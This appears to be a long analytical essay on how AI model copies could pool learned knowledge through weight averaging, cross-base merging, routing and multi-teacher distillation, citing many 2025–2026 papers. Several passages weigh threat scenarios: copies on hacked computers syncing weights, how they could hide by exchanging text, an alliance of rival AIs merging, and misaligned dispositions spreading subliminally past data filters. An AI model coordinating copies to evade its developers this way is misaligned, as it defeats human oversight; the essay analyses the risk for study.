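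Agents may also learn lessons that conflict. One agent's clients might want short reports and another's long ones, and the average of the two would suit neither group. Training copies on ordinary text sorted by topic is only a mild test of this. *HeLoCo* (2026) reports that uneven data "has not been well studied" when copies also synchronise at different times, as working agents probably would. On text in several languages, its method of correcting misaligned updates improved the loss by up to 7.5% over similar methods, which suggests that the updates were substantially misaligned.

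The experiments also don't test Hinton's comparison with 10,000 people, because they measure average loss and general benchmarks. Nobody in these studies put a fact into one copy's data and then asked the shared model about it. It is somewhat reassuring that the shared model matches data-parallel training, but a fact that appears once in a huge dataset has little effect in that kind of training either.

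For AIs acting against their developers' wishes, the need to keep exchanging weights could be a weakness. If each of Sotala's 12,000 copies on hacked computers had a trillion weights and sent them all once, the traffic would come to 24 million gigabytes, and the copies would have to repeat this regularly to keep their weights from diverging. Compression would reduce the total to about a quarter. Exchanging small adapters would reduce it much further, but adapters usually merge less well. The copies could hide far more easily if they exchanged text instead.

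## Merging models that do not share a base

Copies of one AI can keep a recent shared base by exchanging weights as they learn, but AIs from rival companies have no shared base, so averaging their weights would usually produce a useless model. Researchers first tried to solve this by rearranging one model to match the other before averaging. More recently, researchers working with small networks have instead rearranged them to interfere with each other as little as possible.

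### Putting the units in the same order

Separately trained networks may have equivalent units in different places, and *Git Re-Basin* describes several ways to pair them. Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs units that respond alike. Weight matching pairs units with similar weights and needs no data. Another method, which takes much more computation, trains the ordering of one network's units to reduce the merged network's loss. It gave the best results by a small margin.

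Suppose network A has two units with incoming weights of 2.0 and −1.0, and the corresponding units in network B have weights of −0.9 and 2.2. Weight matching scores a pairing by multiplying the paired weights and adding the products. Leaving B's units in place gives 2.0 × (−0.9) + (−1.0) × 2.2 = −4.0, while swapping them gives 2.0 × 2.2 + (−1.0) × (−0.9) = 5.3. The swap scores higher, so the algorithm makes it, and the averaged weights are 2.1 and −0.95. Without the swap they would be 0.55 and 0.6, and neither would be close to the weights that were averaged.

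In a deep network, the best order for one layer's units depends on the order of the units in neighbouring layers, and no known algorithm finds the best combination in a reasonable time. Weight matching instead improves one layer at a time and repeats until nothing changes, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

All three methods removed the barrier between small classifiers of handwritten digits. Weight matching also removed it between two ResNets, a common type of image network, trained on small photographs. These ResNets were much wider than usual, and a barrier remained between those of normal width. On ImageNet, matching removed 67% of the barrier. The merged network classified 51% of the images correctly, compared with 1.4% for an earlier matching method, which did little better than plain averaging.

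These pairs had learned the same task from the same data. In a test closer to pooling knowledge, the researchers split a dataset of photographs in 100 classes between two networks. One network received 80% of the examples from half of the classes and 20% from the rest, and the other received the remainder. The merged network had a lower loss on the whole dataset than either original, but it was no more accurate. It did worse than both an ensemble of the two originals and a single network trained on all the data.

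Loss and accuracy also diverged when the researchers merged five digit classifiers. The merged network's test loss was 0.073, compared with 0.111 for the best original, but its accuracy was 98.3%, slightly lower than that of any of the five originals. Its confidence matched its accuracy better, which lowers the loss without adding knowledge.

*Git Re-Basin* lists other failures, including networks in the early stages of training and networks trained with unsuitable learning rates. It also gives an example in which no reordering of units works. The task is to recognise points in the upper left quarter of a square, so a network must check both a point's height and its horizontal position. One network checks height in its first layer and horizontal position in its second, while the other does the reverse. Reordering only moves units within a layer, so it can't make the two networks compatible,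 even though both do the task perfectly. The researchers chose these weights by hand, and ordinary training may rarely produce such a pair.

### Why matched units lose signal

Merging is harder when networks that started from different random weights have also learned different tasks. Sharma and colleagues trained two VGG16 base models separately on ImageNet, then fine-tuned copies of each into experts on tasks such as recognising pets, satellite images and tissue samples. They used weight matching to find the order of the second base model's neurons that best aligned it with the first, applied that order to the second model's experts, and merged equal numbers of experts from each base model.

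Even after this reordering, the merged model's internal signals varied much less than the experts' signals, and the problem grew worse with depth. The cause is simple. In the first layer, both networks receive the same input, so each merged unit computes the average of two original units' sums. If both sums have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, then

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

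A perfectly matched pair has a correlation of 1 and keeps all its variance, while a pair with a correlation of 0.4 keeps 70%. If every layer lost 30%, less than 3% of the variance would remain after ten layers, and the last layer would receive almost the same signal for every input.

*REPAIR* had proposed a remedy for pairs of networks trained on the same task, which is to rescale each merged unit until its mean and spread match those of the originals. Sharma and colleagues adapted this to several tasks, with a separate correction for each:

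corrected output = expert's mean + (merged output − merged mean) × (expert's spread / merged spread)

Suppose a merged unit has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.5, while the expert's unit has a mean of 2.0 and a spread of 1.5. A merged output of 1.5 then becomes 2.0 + (1.5 − 1.0) × (1.5 / 0.5) = 3.5.

The table shows how much of the experts' accuracy plain averaging kept, with and without this correction.

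| | 4 tasks | 8 tasks | 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared base | 70.9% | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| Two bases, reordered | 43.4% | 35.3% | 29.8% |
| One shared base, rescaled | 88.9% | 81.9% | 73.4% |
| Two bases, reordered and rescaled | 76.8% | 66.7% | 55.3% |

Rescaling made the merges across two bases better than uncorrected merges of same-base experts. But it also improved the same-base merges, which stayed 12 to 18 points ahead. With task arithmetic instead of plain averaging, rescaled merges across two bases kept 85.9% on four tasks. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers used images from the test set to choose task arithmetic's scaling factor, which plain averaging doesn't have.

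The correction also requires a task label for each input and sample data for every task. It adds only 0.3 megabytes per task to a 625-megabyte model, so it can't hold much knowledge, but the result is closer to a merged model with a task switch than to a single model that combines the knowledge for every task. When Sharma and colleagues used one correction for all the tasks, it raised the score for four tasks to 55.7% but cut the score for twelve to 6.8%.

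The conditions were also favourable, since both base models had the same architecture and training images. Sharma and colleagues used only two bases because nobody had shown that more than two can share one alignment.

A shared base doesn't guarantee a good merge either. One paper merged four experts by plain averaging, which kept 59.3% of the accuracy when they shared a weaker transformer base, trained on 1.2 million images, and 93.2% when they shared a base trained on 14 million. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the base, but it also fine-tuned the experts from the stronger base at a tenth of the learning rate, which would have kept them closer together.

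### Rotating a transformer

Language models are transformers, whose structure makes matching harder. Each layer reads a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it, so the list needs one order that suits every layer. Transformers also have attention heads, groups of units that determine which earlier words are relevant, and an alignment must keep each head's units together.

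In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) tried to align five versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Matching the attention heads and the other units within layers reduced the average barrier from 4.95 to 3.71, which is still very large. Reordering the residual stream raised the barrier to more than 7. After matching, the average correlation between paired units never exceeded 0.3, so averaging would lose much of the signal. When they fine-tuned the models for eight language tasks, a similar method lowered the barrier on six and raised it on two.

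Reordering may be too restrictive. The residual stream can also be rotated, if every layer that writes to it applies the rotation and every layer that reads from it reverses the rotation. The rotated model has different weights but gives exactly the same answers. Transformers repeatedly rescale the stream according to its length, and rotation doesn't affect this step because it leaves the length unchanged. For example, a quarter turn changes a stream of two numbers from 3 and 4 to −4 and 3, but its length is still 5.

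In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) searched over rotations as well as reorderings. They began with an alignment based on the weights, then trained that alignment to lower the loss of mixtures near the midpoint. The table gives the barriers for small image transformers trained on 10 or 100 classes and for two small language models built like GPT-2.

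| | Images, 10 classes | Images, 100 classes | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained reordering and rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Assuming the usual natural logarithms, a barrier of 4.35 means that the probability of the correct next word is typically about 77 times lower at the worst point on the line, and a barrier of 0.41 means that it is about 1.5 times lower. This is a great improvement, but a loss of 0.41 would still make a language model noticeably worse.

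The alignment does need training on the task's data. Theus and colleagues used about 3% as many passes through the data as it had taken to train the image models, and 5% as many for the language models. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this training cannot teach the second model anything, because every alignment leaves its answers unchanged. The training only selects, from many equivalent versions of the model, one that averages well with the first.

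Most of the alignment seems to be achievable without training. Training hardly changed the reorderings that weight matching had found, and it adjusted the rotation only slightly. A better way to calculate the rotation from the weights alone might therefore remove most of the remaining barrier.

The method even connected image transformers of different widths, one with a residual stream of 256 numbers and the other with 512. The loss rose in mixtures close to the smaller model, but not in those weighted towards the larger one. In every case, though, both models had trained on the same data for the same task, so removing the loss barrier between them makes merging possible but does not show that merging would combine different skills.

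### Two computations in one network

Very wide networks can be averaged without first matching their units. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random weights and averaged them. At 16 or 32 times the normal width, the merged networks were 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. Randomly shuffling one network's units before averaging did little harm, so the method could not have depended on similar units being in the same place.

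The researchers found that most units in these networks are almost inactive, and that two separately trained networks mostly rely on different ones. A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and its input x is positive:

| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 6x |
| Network B | 0, 1 | 0, 4 | 4x |
| Average of the weights | 1, 0.5 | 1.5, 2 | 2.5x |
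| Sum of the weights | 2, 1 | 3, 4 | 10x |

Network A uses only the first unit and network B uses only the second. An ensemble that averages their outputs gives 5x. Averaging their weights gives 2.5x, half the ensemble's output. Adding the weights instead gives 10x, the sum of the two outputs. Both merges keep the two computations separate, because each still has its own unit.

Averaging halves the signal at every layer of weights, so for a network with L layers

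output of the averaged network = (output of A + output of B) / 2^L

This shrinkage makes the classifier less confident, which raises the loss, but it doesn't change which class the classifier chooses, because all the classes' scores shrink together. Ito and colleagues corrected for the shrinkage by multiplying all the scores by one constant, estimated from a fifth of the test images. After the correction, the loss barriers were below 0.1.

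Such a merged network is effectively an ensemble stored in one set of weights. It keeps both models' computations and combines their answers at the end, but only one network has to run. Because it keeps both computations, adding the weights preserves the full strength of each model's contribution, which an ordinary average would dilute.

However, the saving is less impressive than it sounds. A layer 16 times as wide has about 256 times as many weights, so two networks of normal width would have far fewer weights than one of these merged networks. An engineer could also build an ensemble in one network by hand, placing two networks of 512 units per layer side by side in layers of 1,024 and setting the weights between them to zero. The finding is interesting because it shows that ordinary training can leave enough unused space for a second network.

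Most of the experiments used fairly strong weight decay, a penalty during training that pushes weights towards zero. When the decay was much weaker, the networks used more of their capacity and the merges had large barriers.

In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) made better use of the available space. They reordered one network's units to keep the two computations apart. For each layer, they looked for the order that minimised

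interference = |W_A a_B|² + |W_B a_A|²

Here a_A and a_B are the signals leaving the layer in each network, and W_A and W_B are the weights that receive them in the next layer. The interference is zero if neither network's weights respond to the other's signals. The researchers could estimate it from sample inputs or from the weights alone. The table uses the second method and shows percent accuracy for pairs of networks trained on the same photographs.

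| | Original networks | Plain average | Weight matching | Kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, normal width, 10 classes | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.1 |
| VGG-11, 2 times as wide, 100 classes | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 65.0 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, 10 classes | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 89.5 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times as wide, 100 classes | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 |

With sample inputs, the two ResNet merges rose to 92.0% and 73.2%. In all four cases, keeping the computations apart worked better than making them similar, and in one of them it worked at normal width. Weight matching was slightly better on handwritten digits, where the two networks probably learn very similar features.

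The next experiment merged two networks that had learned different things. One classifier was trained on five of the ten classes of photograph, and the other on the remaining five. Weight matching did worse than plain averaging, presumably because the networks had fewer similar units to pair up. Adding the weights while keeping the two networks' computations apart gave 83.3% accuracy with wide ResNets, without further training, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the originals and 65.3% for another recent matching method.

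The task was easier than recognising ten classes because the merged network did not have to tell which half an image came from. It had only five outputs, each shared by one class from each half, so the same output could mean an aeroplane or a dog. It still recognised most images from both halves, although each original network had been trained on only one.

Keeping the computations apart limits the kind of pooling that Sotala and Valpola imagined. If an economist's computation never uses anything from a physicist's, the merged network can combine their final answers but can't use an intermediate result from one in the reasoning of the other. It would be more like two experts voting than one expert who knows both fields. The merge alone would not connect the two computations, though further training might.

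Space also limits how many models can fit. Suppose each of ten networks uses a random tenth of the units. A unit used by one network then has only a 39% chance of being unused by the other nine. Carefully reordering the units could give each network its own tenth, but would leave no room for an eleventh network. Copies that know mostly the same things would waste much of the space by storing their shared knowledge repeatedly.

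### Language models with different layouts

Language models can also differ in architecture, so that their weights do not even come in tables of the same size. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, transfer weights from a large source model into a smaller target model that has seen little text in some language or field. No one-to-one match between their units is possible, so the method works out which mixture of source units best corresponds to each target unit:

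1. Run both models on the same small set of inputs and record how strongly each unit responds.
2. Set the cost of linking two units at 1 minus the correlation between their responses.
3. Use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, to decide how much of each source unit should go into each target unit. Do the same for whole layers.
4. Use these proportions to convert the source model's weights into tables that fit the target model.
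5. Blend the converted weights into the target's most active units and leave the rest alone.

For the chosen units,

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × converted weights

where α lies between 0 and 1. If a target unit corresponds equally to two source units, for example, its converted weights are a blend of theirs.

Cui and colleagues report consistent improvements over the original small models in languages such as Cantonese, Malaysian and Thai, and in specialised fields. They also trained the target model further while keeping the transferred part fixed. This worked better than giving the original target the same training, so the extra training does not explain the whole gain.

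This kind of transfer is much less ambitious than merging two minds. The target keeps its layout and most of its weights, and the aim is to improve it where it is weak, not to preserve everything the source knows. Much of the source's knowledge could not fit in the target anyway if, for example, the source's layers are twice as wide, which gives each of its weight tables four times as many numbers. A correlation between two units' responses on a small set of inputs is also weak evidence of how they behave on rare facts.

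Small gains from a transfer like this would need checking, because someone has to choose α and the number of units to change. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a small disturbance to the weights changes whether 50 of the answers are right, with each change equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The score would typically move by about 0.7 points. If someone tried ten settings, each with an independent effect, the best of them would beat the original model by about 1.1 points by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the settings on one set of questions and test them on another.

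A comparison with random noise is just as important, because language models tolerate some noise in their weights with almost no change in their scores. A useful control would replace the converted weights with random numbers of the same size. If the gain remained, it could not have come from the source model's knowledge. A more direct test is to ask the merged model questions that only the source model could answer before the merge.

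### How far the limit still holds

Models can be merged without a shared base. Ito and colleagues took networks that had started from different random weights and trained on separate halves of a photograph dataset, and combined most of their skills without further training. This comes close to confirming that AIs with separate origins can merge what they know, but only for small image classifiers with the same architecture.

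The limit still holds in practice for large language models. None of these experiments took two separately pretrained models of current size, merged them in roughly equal shares with little or no training, and kept the distinctive skills of both. Theus and colleagues came closest by aligning two small models with the same architecture, vocabulary and training books, but some of the barrier remained. Models from rival companies may differ in all these ways, and each difference makes it harder to find weights that correspond.

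Bostrom's doubt about transferring memories between unrelated machine minds was therefore reasonable, but too general. Part of the incompatibility comes from the order of the units and the rotation of the residual stream, and software can already undo much of that in small models. The rest may come from differences in what the models have learned or how they compute it. Verma and Elbayad found low correlations in BERT, which is consistent with such differences, but they considered only reorderings, so better alignment methods might find closer matches.

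An alliance of AIs from rival companies could not currently rely on merging their weights. It could instead train one model on another's outputs, or move all its work onto copies of a single base model.

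## How developers pool what separate models have learned

AI companies face an easier problem than rival AIs would, because a company's specialist models usually come from one base model, and the company can look inside all of them, run them side by side and train them on any data it likes. Song and Zheng call merging a mainstream part of language-model development. Developers' technical reports from 2025 and 2026 partly support this, but they also show that several companies combine their specialists by distillation instead.

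### Merging at Cohere

*Command A* (2025) gives a detailed account of merging in a released model. The model has 111 billion weights and comes from the Canadian company Cohere, whose teams merged six experts twice:

1. They fine-tuned the base model to follow instructions.
2. From that model they trained six experts on example answers, one each for code, safety, mathematics, languages, long texts and answering from retrieved documents.
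3. They averaged the six experts into one model.
4. From the merged model they trained six new experts, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and good answers earn a reward.
5. They averaged these as well, then trained the result further to improve its style.

The second set of experts all started from the first merged model, much as copies in synchronised training start each round from the same weights.

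Both merges were weighted averages, so giving the code expert more influence left less for the others, and Cohere found the resulting losses hard to predict. The teams searched for good shares by hand and by testing small changes. More complex methods, including task vectors, brought no significant improvement. At this size, even large changes in an expert's share moved the scores in its subject by only 2% or 3%.

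On average, the merged model scored 1.8% below the best expert, with the largest losses in code. A little more fine-tuning, at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than usual, raised many scores to the expert's level or above.

The experts had to be prepared for merging, however. Cohere left out one expert at a time and found cases in which one damaged another, sometimes only because their training data was formatted slightly differently. The teams therefore gave every expert some data from the other subjects. They concluded that keeping the experts consistent mattered more than making each as good as possible, and the strongest reasoning models sometimes produced worse merges. AI copies that learned from whatever work they happened to do would not have been prepared in this way.

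Cohere also merged models that were more alike. It averaged two or three code experts that differed only in their random seed. It also mixed experts with their base model to restore their ability to handle long texts, which fine-tuning had weakened. These merges resemble the soups and checkpoint averages that other developers report.

### What a small loss can hide

A drop of 1.8% sounds negligible, but the scores include what the experts inherited from their base. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, show how much difference this makes. They worked with six specialists at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The common base averaged 70.10 across the six subjects, the specialists averaged 73.67 in their own subjects, and a plain average of the weights scored 70.96. The merged model was therefore less than 4% below the specialists, but it had kept only a quarter of what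 they had gained:

(70.96 − 70.10) / (73.67 − 70.10) = 0.24

In that setting, even a 1.8% drop would erase more than a third of the gain. Cohere's experts may have improved much more over their base model, in which case the same drop would matter less.

Published results also favour successful merges. Cohere chose each model's share by looking at scores, so the merge it reports is the best one it found. Companies have little reason to write up merges they abandoned, and the leading closed laboratories disclose little about how they combine models. The reports can show that merging sometimes works at a large scale, but not how often it fails.

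### Distilling specialists into one model

Many of the 2026 reports describe multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student practises on answers it writes itself. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, explain the version used at the Chinese company Xiaomi:

1. Developers fine-tune a base model on a broad range of tasks. This model will be the student.
2. They train copies of it into specialists, each by reinforcement learning in its own subject.
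3. The student answers a question, and the specialist in that subject computes how likely it would have been to choose each token of the answer.
4. The student's weights move so that its probabilities become more like the specialist's, and the process repeats with new questions.

In the simplest version, each token earns the reward

log(specialist's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist would have given it 0.6, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1, and the token becomes more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the specialist would have given it 0.1, the reward is about −1.6 and the token becomes less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer, whereas this method gives one for every token. The student also learns how to continue after its own mistakes, which it would rarely see if it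 only copied the specialists' answers.

Xiaomi used the method for a model with 309 billion weights (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than ten teachers for one student, and presents distillation as a way to avoid the losses common in weight merging. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one trained for reasoning and long tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

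*MOPD-Router* (2026) adds Kimi K3, GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 to the list. The last two differ somewhat, because their developers distilled across successive stages of training to integrate or restore abilities that fade from one stage to the next, according to *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026).

Xiaomi's results show both how well distillation can work and where it falls short:

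| | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student outperformed its teachers in mathematics. In web research it closed less than a third of the gap with its teacher, and it got worse at creative writing, where its teacher was an unchanged copy of itself. Ma and colleagues' later table for the same model covers only benchmarks whose teachers were trained with reinforcement learning, so it omits the web research and creative writing results.

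### Merging and distillation compared

Ma and colleagues also compared the main methods on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights and three specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. For each specialist, they measured how much of its gain over the common starting model the combined model kept, as a share of that gain, then averaged the three shares.

| Method | Gain kept | Work needed to combine | Need for a common base |
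|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 33% | Arithmetic and testing | Essential |
| Task arithmetic | 86% | Arithmetic and testing | Essential |
| Training on specialists' written answers | 82% | A training run | None |
| On-policy distillation | 94% | A training run with the specialists at hand | Strong advantage |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 88% | None, but one long run covers every subject | Only one model |
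| One subject after another | 78% | None, but the runs must follow in order | Only one model |

Plain averaging clearly failed, but the differences among the other methods are less certain. On the software benchmark, the distilled model solved 50.4% of 500 tasks, while task arithmetic and joint training each solved 48.8%, a difference of eight tasks. Task arithmetic came within about two points of joint training overall, even though it needs no further training.

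In joint training, if one team needs to change its rewards or restart its run, every team has to restart, a practical drawback that these scores don't measure. Training the subjects in sequence can erode what the model learned earlier. In Ma and colleagues' test, accuracy in mathematics fell while the model was learning software engineering. Training separate specialists avoids both problems, which helps explain why companies do it even when joint training would work nearly as well.

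Ma and colleagues' specialists had learned only by reinforcement learning, which tends to keep a model close to its starting point. Liang and colleagues' six specialists had also gone through large-scale supervised fine-tuning and had drifted further. Merging worked much less well for them, with task arithmetic keeping 37% of their gain and TIES 42%. Basic on-policy distillation kept 30%, and training on the specialists' written answers kept only 11%. Liang and colleagues' improved form of distillation kept 97%, compared with 80% for the best earlier method. The whole gain was only 3.6 points, so that lead of 17 percentage points is 0.6 points in actual scores.

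In a second test, where merging could reduce performance much more, Liang and colleagues used public models. They started from a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and combined five specialists. The last column shows how similar each specialist was to the base model, measured by how many of their 32 most likely next tokens were the same.

| | Base | Specialist | Plain average | Distilled | Overlap |
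|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 59.1 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 75.0 | 84% |
| Following instructions | 24.9 | 59.4 | 38.0 | 58.8 | 77% |
| Tool use | 5.3 | 66.7 | 10.5 | 69.3 | 69% |
| Law | 61.8 | 73.4 | 66.5 | 71.6 | 69% |
| Medicine | 69.5 | 80.7 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 66% |

The averaged model kept 62% of the gain in finance but only 8% of the gain in tool use, where the base model had almost no ability. Distillation kept nearly all of the gain in both. Only the finance and instruction specialists had been trained with reinforcement learning, and they were also the two closest to the base model.

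To see why averaging preserves some skills and loses others, Liang and colleagues gradually moved the weights from the base model towards each of the six Kuaishou specialists. Most of the gain in business understanding came while the weights were still close to the base. General reasoning and tasks that used business software hardly improved, and sometimes got worse, until the weights were close to the specialist's. A plain average of the base and six specialists moves only a seventh of the way towards each specialist, which is far enough for business understanding but not for general reasoning or software tasks.

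### Starting from a merge

Averaging and distillation work well together. Liang and colleagues started their student from the plain average of the common base and all the specialists, and then distilled. Before a final round of refinement, this kept 91% of the gain, compared with 71% when the student started from the base. The merged student already matched its teachers more closely, so it could learn more from their corrections. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes the same sequence for five specialists in image tasks such as reading text and operating a screen.

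Distillation takes more computing than merging but little compared with training a large model. Liang and colleagues' whole procedure took 585 chip-hours on H100s, or about 18 hours on the 32 chips they used. Memory can be a bigger problem. The twelve specialists behind Solar Open 2 have 250 billion weights each, so at two bytes per weight they take up 6 terabytes in total. The developers kept copies in ordinary computer memory and loaded one at a time onto the AI chips.

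A firm like Patel's would recombine its specialists many times, so small losses could compound. Ma and colleagues tried a second round, using the distilled student as the starting point for new specialists in mathematics and instruction following. The first student had kept 94% of the original specialists' gain. The new specialists reached 103% of that gain, and the student distilled from them reached 99%. So training added more than distillation lost, at least over two rounds in familiar subjects.

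The number of specialists is another limit. Liang and colleagues have used their method internally on dozens of specialists, but warn that training long enough for the subjects that are slowest to learn takes a lot of compute. If the required training grew in proportion to the number of specialists, a thousand would need more than 160 times as much as six.

### What distillation can miss

A student can learn only what the training questions bring out. Liang and colleagues chose questions that a specialist answered correctly and the base model got wrong, and the student kept 91% of the gain. With randomly chosen questions it kept 77%, and a random collection ten times as large raised that only to 84%. These developers knew what each specialist was for, but a copy that had learned something unexpected at work might have knowledge that no question in the collection tests.

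The mathematics of on-policy distillation creates a further problem for surprising discoveries. Let p be the student's probability for a token and q the specialist's. Training usually minimises the distance

D = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

Suppose a specialist has learned a new fact and gives the right word a probability of 0.9, while the student gives it 0.0001. The two models agree on the relative chances of all the other words, so D is about 2.3. A model calculates a raw score for each word and then turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of D with respect to the right word's score is

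p × (log(p / q) − D) = 0.0001 × (−9.1 − 2.3) = −0.0011

This slope is close to zero, so training barely raises the score. The distance weights each word by the student's probability, so words with almost no probability under the student hardly count. If the distance instead weighted words by the specialist's probability, the slope would be p − q, or about −0.9, nearly 800 times as steep.

But when Liang and colleagues reversed the distance, the share of the gain kept fell from 91% to 45%, because the student spread its probability over too many words. The version that works best for broad skills may therefore be a poor way to pass on an isolated discovery. Training the student on a sentence that states the fact would push it strongly towards the right word, but someone would have to know which sentence to write.

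### Teachers with a different base

On-policy distillation doesn't average weights, but it may still depend on the teacher and student sharing a base. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics. The student's score on the AIME 2026 competition fell from 54.5% before distillation to 51.6%, whereas learning from the original specialist raised it to 65.3%. Under a second version of the training goal, which compared the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the student solved less than 1% of the problems.

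Initially, the student's probabilities differed from those of its new teacher, the larger model, by about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. The larger model assigned a low probability to most of what the student wrote, so the feedback mainly steered the student away from certain outputs. The researchers kept all the other settings the same, and a slower or more gradual procedure might have worked better. But both models came from the same company, and models from rival companies would probably differ more.

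Written answers are much easier to use across model families. Before any of these experiments, the same student had learned to follow instructions partly by training on answers written by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. Written answers leave out the probabilities the teacher gave to words it did not choose, but any model that can read the text can train on it.

The FuseLLM method passes on those probabilities as well. Models from different families divide text differently. One might treat "merging" as a single token and another as "merg" and "ing", so their lists of probabilities don't line up. FuseLLM matches the tokens and then trains a target model on the aligned probabilities. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that FuseLLM and successors such as FuseChat and InfiFusion need no common base, but do need suitable data, access to the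 source models and further training.

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of transferring skills from Qwen to Llama. They tested the models on extracting information from text, such as names and the relations between them, and scored the results by F1, which falls when a model misses items or reports wrong ones.

| | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuned on each task | 84.4 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on each task | 78.4 |
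| Average of Llama experts' weights | 67.6 |
| FuseLLM, from Qwen to Llama | 63.2 |
| Two ensembles across families | 41.2 and 41.8 |

FuseLLM did worse than merging within the Llama family. On one set of texts about vehicles, Qwen scored 98.9 and Llama's expert 79.5, but FuseLLM reached only 74.7, so Qwen's advantage did not carry over. The ensembles did worst of all, although ensembles of same-base experts usually do well. Chen and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, which translates adapters between families and scored 71.4, so other researchers might get better results from FuseLLM. Even so, the test shows that combining models without a common base gives worse results than merging models that share one.

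### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models with a common base can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on the lists. Afterwards, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment could spread the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different bases.

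They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Take one output of the model on any one input, and let J be the list of slopes that tell how this output responds to each weight. The teacher has moved a small distance t from the base, which changes its output by about J · t. The student starts at the base and takes one step to make its output more like the teacher's. That step is

s = η × (J · t) × J

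where η is the learning rate. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add the products:

s · t = η × (J · t)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input. Suppose the teacher's change is (0.3, 0.1) and the slopes are (1, 2). The teacher's output rises by 0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the student moves by (0.05, 0.10). Multiplying the two changes entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.015 + 0.010 = 0.025, which is positive. If the teacher's change came from a small step of training to express a love of owls, the student's step would not raise the loss on that task, even though the input was about numbers.

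A student with a different base has different slopes. If its slopes were (−2, 1) and it had the same gap of 0.5 to close, it would move by (−0.10, 0.05). The sum of products would be −0.025, so the student would move slightly against the teacher's change while learning to give the same output.

The proof covers only small steps and allows the effect to be zero, so it does not predict how strongly a trait will spread. But it gives a reason to expect that specialists distilled into a student with the same base will pass on some of their dispositions along with their skills. That would help a group of copies keep the same goals, but it could also spread a bad disposition that only one of them had acquired. Checking the training data for harmful content would not reliably stop a bad disposition from spreading.

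### Experts kept apart

A developer can also keep the experts' weights separate within a single model. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained experts separately on different data and then placed them behind the router of a mixture-of-experts model. They trained each expert alongside the same frozen public model, so the experts learned to work with it and could be combined later. The combined model did about 10% better on average than earlier merging methods.

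The data owners never had to share their data, and any of them could later withdraw an expert by removing its blocks. Withdrawal is much harder after a merge or distillation, because both mix all the contributions together. But the experts still needed a common base, and each one makes the model larger.

Routing among experts loses little of what they learned because it leaves their weights unchanged. But because the weights also stay separate, a copy running one expert's blocks can't use what the others learned. The pool contains all the knowledge, but the router has to select the part each problem needs, which is harder when a discovery depends on an unexpected connection between two fields.

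### Summaries, internal signals and direct edits

Written summaries are the simplest of the three other ways Patel mentions for AIs to absorb what their copies have learned. They work between any two models that share a language. Putting text in the prompt also worked better than adapters for answering questions about documents, but text is less reliable for passing on skills. Training on specialists' written answers kept most of the gain in Ma and colleagues' experiment but little of it in Liang and colleagues'. A short summary would presumably convey less of a skill than thousands of worked answers.

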